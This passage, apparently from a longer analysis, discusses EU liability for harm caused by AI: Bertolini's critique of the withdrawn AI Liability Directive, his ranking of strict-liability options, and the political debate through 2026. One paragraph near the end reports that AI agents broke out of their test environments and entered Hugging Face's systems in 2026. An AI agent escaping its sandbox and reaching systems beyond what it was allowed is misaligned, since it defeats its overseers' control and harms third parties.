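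Some of the reasons claimants avoided the older directive would not have applied to the AI Liability Directive. The older directive excluded property damage below €500 and damage to the defective product itself. Bertolini describes a 2016 Italian case about a camper van, worth more than €70,000, that had caught fire. The court refused compensation for the van because it was the defective product, and considered damages only for the belongings inside. The AI Liability Directive contained no such limits and let national law decide which losses a victim could recover. The comparison is more convincing for another deterrent, the difficulty of proving a defect and its link to the damage, because the AI Liability Directive would have left claimants a similar task.

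### A common minimum

The proposal deliberately allowed victims to rely on national rules that were better for them. It followed a minimum harmonisation approach, in which EU law sets a lower limit and each country may give claimants more. The European Commission expressly mentioned reversals of the burden of proof and strict liability as rules that countries could keep. An Italian pedestrian who used Article 2050 would have been exercising a right the proposal protected. The directive would have done her no harm, and a claimant in a country with less generous rules would have gained something.

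The EU had taken the opposite approach to defective products. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) describes that directive as exhaustively harmonising the matters it explicitly covers, so countries may not set more generous rules on them. Despite this harmonisation, Bertolini finds that Germany and France apply the directive very differently.

Minimum harmonisation does more to protect victims than to make national laws uniform. A company operating robots in Italy and Germany would still have faced different liability in each country, and either country could have adopted rules more favourable to victims. Li and Schütte think a country could even have extended disclosure to AI systems that are not high-risk, although this might have conflicted with the AI Act's lighter treatment of them. Bertolini's objection is therefore strong against the Commission's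 promise of a level playing field for business, but much weaker against its promise of better protection for victims.

The European Commission also had a political reason to limit the proposal to rules on proof. Private law rests on long national traditions, and the Commission expected member states to resist coordinated reform without a clear benefit for the internal market. Many of them already used rebuttable presumptions, so the proposed tools would have been familiar. Li and Schütte point out that member states had never agreed on a common law of damages, and consider it unrealistic to harmonise AI liability before they do. They also cite economic research according to which differences between national rules do not by themselves justify harmonisation. Stronger reasons would be cross-border harm, or countries weakening protection to compete for business.

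Bertolini and the Commission draw opposite lessons from the failure of earlier attempts to harmonise general private law, including the Commission's 2011 proposal for a Common European Sales Law, which had a fairly limited scope. The Commission tried to limit interference with national law by changing little in each case. Bertolini thinks the AI Liability Directive still invited the same resistance, because it would have affected every fault-based regime in Europe whenever an AI system was involved. He considers a separate liability rule for a small, clearly defined group of systems less intrusive, even though it would change much more within that group.

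## Withdrawal, adoption unchanged, or strict liability

On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. When Bertolini completed his study that July, he wrote that the Commission was still considering withdrawing the proposal. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, according to its official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published on 6 October. Bertolini's advice therefore reached the Parliament at about the time the Commission made its decision.

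### The Commission's reasons and Bertolini's answers

Officially, the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission would consider another proposal or a different approach. According to LexisNexis, the Commission added the directive to its withdrawal list at the last minute under pressure from Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, as part of a drive to simplify EU law. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Virkkunen also argued the directive would have led to fragmented national rules.

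The announcement came after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that governments had shown little interest in the proposal from the start.

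Still, the legislators had had little time to agree. According to the European Parliament's page on the proposal, they suspended their discussions until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text in July 2024. The Commission announced the withdrawal seven months later. At that point, the Parliament was planning a final vote for February 2026, and Poland, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, wanted to continue.

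Bertolini shares Virkkunen's worry about fragmentation but draws the opposite conclusion, that the EU should write a better rule. He answers the simplification argument by arguing that liability rules cost companies much less in advance than the AI Act does. He also argues that if the EU does nothing, companies will have to follow up to 27 national regimes, which he considers over-regulation in itself. He finds it contradictory to regulate AI in detail before an accident and then omit compensation rules to save companies money.

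The point about national regimes is strong for a company that operates across borders but matters little to one that sells only at home. The point about costs is weaker, because a company facing strict liability would have to buy insurance before its first accident. Neither answer addresses the deadlock. Bertolini expects a narrow special rule to meet less political resistance, but governments that would not accept easier proof might well have rejected strict liability too.

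### What the revised Product Liability Directive leaves out

Without the AI Liability Directive, the revised Product Liability Directive is the main EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Bertolini sees it as useful in rare cases but never meant to cover every accident involving an automated task.

Bertolini's main objection is that a product counts as defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The producer of a scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient is liable. But if diagnostic software overlooks a lesion in the scanner's images, he would call that poor performance, which the directive does not cover. He concedes that a court might stretch the concept of a defect to include it.

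The distinction between an unsafe product and one that performs badly is less clear than Bertolini suggests. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is unsafe because it performs badly, and a patient could argue the same about software meant to detect cancer. Whether courts will accept this argument is uncertain, and he is right that victims cannot yet rely on it.

His other objections concern limits that the reform kept or did not remove:

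- Producers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when they sold the product.
- Owners still cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an autonomous car crashes.
- The directive covers products but not services, although many people will encounter AI through a service.

The revised directive lets courts presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. Bertolini thinks this gives judges too much freedom. A generous judge could hold a producer liable on little more than proof of damage, while a cautious one could dismiss the same claim.

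### National laws

Bertolini expects national law to decide most everyday cases, and he thinks it could influence which machines companies build. A producer that must pay for every accident may prefer a car without a steering wheel, so that no driver can interfere. Another design may prevail if the owner must pay even when the car drives itself.

Bertolini gave evidence on Italy's AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025, two months before he finished the study. His slides, *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025* (Bertolini, 2025), explained that the AI Act mainly governs product safety and that national law applies once a product is certified. An employer might therefore buy a lawful monitoring system and still break Italian labour law by using it. He also criticised the bill for adopting the AI Act's vague definitions and asked for clearer rules on copyright and the role of the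 data protection authority. *Artificial Intelligence* (Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, 2025) reports that he warned companies would face more uncertainty. The slides did not cover civil liability.

Italy passed the bill that autumn. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) sets general principles for AI and requires courts to interpret them in line with the AI Act. It creates no new liability regime, but Article 24 authorises the government to protect injured people in civil cases, including through special rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes. Italy could therefore introduce on its own the kind of help that the EU had just abandoned. This supports Bertolini's prediction that countries would act on their own, although Article 24 only authorises such rules and does not create them. In July 2026 the Chamber of Deputies held hearings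 on a draft decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act, for which one witness submitted *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento al Regolamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026).

### Four options and a ranking

Bertolini compares four courses of action by their effect on national law, on compensation and litigation, and on innovation. He ranks them as follows:

| Rank | Option | Position of an injured person |
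|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict liability for high-risk AI | The provider or deployer pays, however careful it was |
| 2 | A separate fault rule for high-risk AI | The provider or deployer pays unless it proves that it took care |
| 3 | Withdrawal without a replacement | She relies on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive |
| 4 | Adoption unchanged | She has the same rights, plus disclosure and the presumption of causation |

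Bertolini ranks adopting the directive unchanged below withdrawing it, even though adoption would have given victims everything they have now and some extra help. He believes the help would have been too small to matter and that courts would have struggled to fit it into national law. His decisive objection is political. He expects that legislators would have considered AI liability settled once the EU had a directive on it, so a weak law would have prevented or delayed a good one. He states this ranking with varying certainty, calling adoption "possibly worse" than withdrawal on one page of his conclusions and rejecting it outright on the next.

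Article 5 of the proposal weakens his argument because it would have required the Commission to consider his preferred solution. The Commission had to review the directive five years after the deadline for putting it into national law, and examine whether some AI systems needed strict liability and compulsory insurance. But member states had two years to implement the directive, so the review would have come about seven years after it entered into force, and the Commission would not have had to propose anything. The Product Liability Directive is a discouraging precedent, since the EU took 39 years to replace it.

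Bertolini also expects the EU to set the subject aside "for a long time" after a withdrawal. Both of his lowest-ranked options would delay a better law, but only adoption came with a date for reconsidering strict liability. He assumes in his ranking that legislators find it harder to amend an existing directive than to start again. He offers no evidence for this, and by late October 2026, a year after the official notice, the Commission was still defending the withdrawal.

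### How strict liability would work

Bertolini takes his preferred rule, strict liability for high-risk AI systems, from the Parliament's 2020 draft. A company could not avoid paying by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The main defence would be force majeure, though he is open to another if the victim was completely reckless.

Suppose the delivery robot counts as high-risk. The pedestrian with the broken wrist would claim from the restaurant, which used the robot in its business, and would not have to find out whether the software, the map or an employee was to blame. The restaurant's insurer would probably pay without a lawsuit. If a chain's robots make a million deliveries a year and injure five people, with average compensation of €20,000, the cost per delivery is

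5 × €20,000 / 1,000,000 = €0.10.

These figures are invented, and a real premium would also include the insurer's expenses and profit. The chain could add the cost to the delivery price, but how much of it customers would accept depends on how easily they can do without the service.

The chain could also try to recover money from the manufacturer. It would have more technical knowledge and a better reason to sue than any single pedestrian, and it could combine the claims if all five accidents had the same cause. It could negotiate a discount or switch to a safer supplier, too. Bertolini expects such pressure to make safer systems more competitive.

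Recourse is less certain than Bertolini implies. He expects companies to recover what they pay victims through contracts and the revised Product Liability Directive, but the directive would require proof of a defect. A hospital that compensated a patient for a missed lesion might find that the software's poor performance did not count as a defect. If its contract with the software company also excluded such claims, the hospital would bear the loss alone.

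Bertolini assumes that rational companies will buy insurance, but a small restaurant without it might be unable to pay for a serious injury. The Parliament's draft made insurance compulsory for this reason. It also limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Bertolini rejects such limits because they would be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car that injures several people. He would leave the recoverable types of damage to national law, so a person with a broken wrist could still receive more compensation in one country than in another.

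### One liable party or two

Bertolini's main criticism of the 2020 draft is that one AI system could have several operators. He imagines a man with two nerve-controlled artificial arms who dies when his car leaves the road. The man may have steered badly, the arms may have misread a signal, or a technician may have serviced them poorly. The draft made every liable operator answerable for the full damage, but someone would first have to establish which operators were liable. If every operator had to pay regardless of the cause, each would insure against the same accident, and the total cost would rise.

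Bertolini therefore wants victims to have a single defendant. Yet to match the AI Act, he would preferably make two parties liable, the provider and the deployer, though he denies that their responsibilities would overlap. The provider would pay if the victim was using a product sold under its name, and a business would pay as deployer if it was using the system professionally.

This works for the pedestrian, who would claim from the restaurant, and for a family whose own household robot hurts a child, because the AI Act does not treat private users as deployers. It is less clear who would be liable when a self-employed doctor uses a hospital's software, since both might be deployers. Bertolini also suggests that provider and deployer could each be liable for the whole amount, which would bring back the double insurance he criticises. A legislator could resolve both problems by stating that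 the provider is liable only if there is no professional deployer, and by specifying which deployer is liable when there are several.

Strict liability would not remove every question about causation either. In the wording Bertolini adopts, the damage must result from an activity or process driven by the AI system, so the owner of the parked vehicle in his earlier example might still have to show that the automated system, not the driver, was steering. He criticised the AI Liability Directive for requiring similar proof. His rule would remove the dispute about fault and how that fault influenced the system. In cases of shared control, however, it would need a further provision, such as one making the company liable for any accident while the system was on.

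### The second-best rule

If legislators refuse strict liability, Bertolini would accept a fault rule for high-risk systems. The company would have to prove it took care, and the AI Act would determine the exact duties of providers and deployers. If an untraceable hacker took control of a restaurant's robot, the restaurant would have to pay, though Bertolini would drop this provision if it met too much opposition. He would delete the presumption of causation and could keep disclosure in a simpler form.

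This rule measures conduct against a list of duties, so it uses the objective idea of fault that he objected to in the AI Liability Directive. He defends it by arguing that it would be self-contained, so a judge would apply it in place of the national rule and would not have to combine two ideas of fault in one case. That answers most of his objection, which was more to combining the two ideas than to objective fault itself.

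Bertolini does not answer his own objection from 2022, that a reversed burden of proof would discourage doctors from using diagnostic software. His second-best rule comes from the same article of the Parliament's draft as the rule he criticised then. Limiting it to high-risk systems would not spare these doctors, because much diagnostic software needs outside certification as a medical device and therefore counts as high-risk. Strict liability would disadvantage them even more against doctors who work without AI. Bertolini could reply that a hospital would usually be the deployer and could insure itself, but a doctor with her own practice would still have a reason to avoid the software.

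### Other positions

Axel Voss, the German conservative who sponsored the 2020 draft and led the Parliament's work on the directive, also opposed the withdrawal. Bird & Bird report that in July 2024 he worried about overlaps with the revised Product Liability Directive, though he saw enough gaps to justify continuing. But in May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

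The law firm Reed Smith, which advises businesses, welcomed the withdrawal. It argues in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* that ordinary civil law and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough.

Philipp Hacker wrote the impact assessment that the Parliament published in September 2024. Like Bertolini, he favoured some strict liability and a directly applicable regulation, which would leave member states less room to differ. But Hacker wanted to widen the law to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general. According to Bertolini, Hacker also supported disclosure and presumptions. Bertolini wants a narrow rule that would make both largely unnecessary.

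Their disagreement qualifies Bertolini's claim that the experts were unanimous. He writes that five of the six expert reports he counts called for a separate strict regime, though his own table shows only four, and he includes only reports that EU institutions requested. In a footnote he mentions that Gerhard Wagner, a German legal scholar, disagrees with him about how clear and simple the Parliament's strict rule would be. The reports show broad support for strict liability among the institutions' advisers but no agreement on which systems it should cover or what should accompany it.

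### The debate in 2026

The question returned after AI agents broke out of their test environments. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in summer 2026. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argued that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when such experiments cause harm.

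On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated global rules for AI and disagreed over the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability. Days earlier, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had pointed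 out that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

Benifei's point matches Bertolini's, but Soares mentions neither Bertolini nor his study in her account of the dispute. Agius Saliba's request is close to the option Bertolini ranks last, unless the Commission rewrites the text first.

Bertolini's own rule might not have covered the incidents that revived the debate. It would apply only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose AI agent does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. The agents were also still in testing and had not yet been sold or used professionally in a way that would clearly make someone a provider or deployer. Bertolini accepts that a precise rule will not cover some applications and would let legislators extend it later. Hacker's broader scope would fit these cases better, but it would have the vague boundaries that Bertolini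 wants to avoid.

The discussion has since extended to consumer products. In November 2026 Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, held a seminar on harm to children from chatbots, announced in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the strict liability Bertolini proposes would cover it only if the EU expanded the high-risk category.
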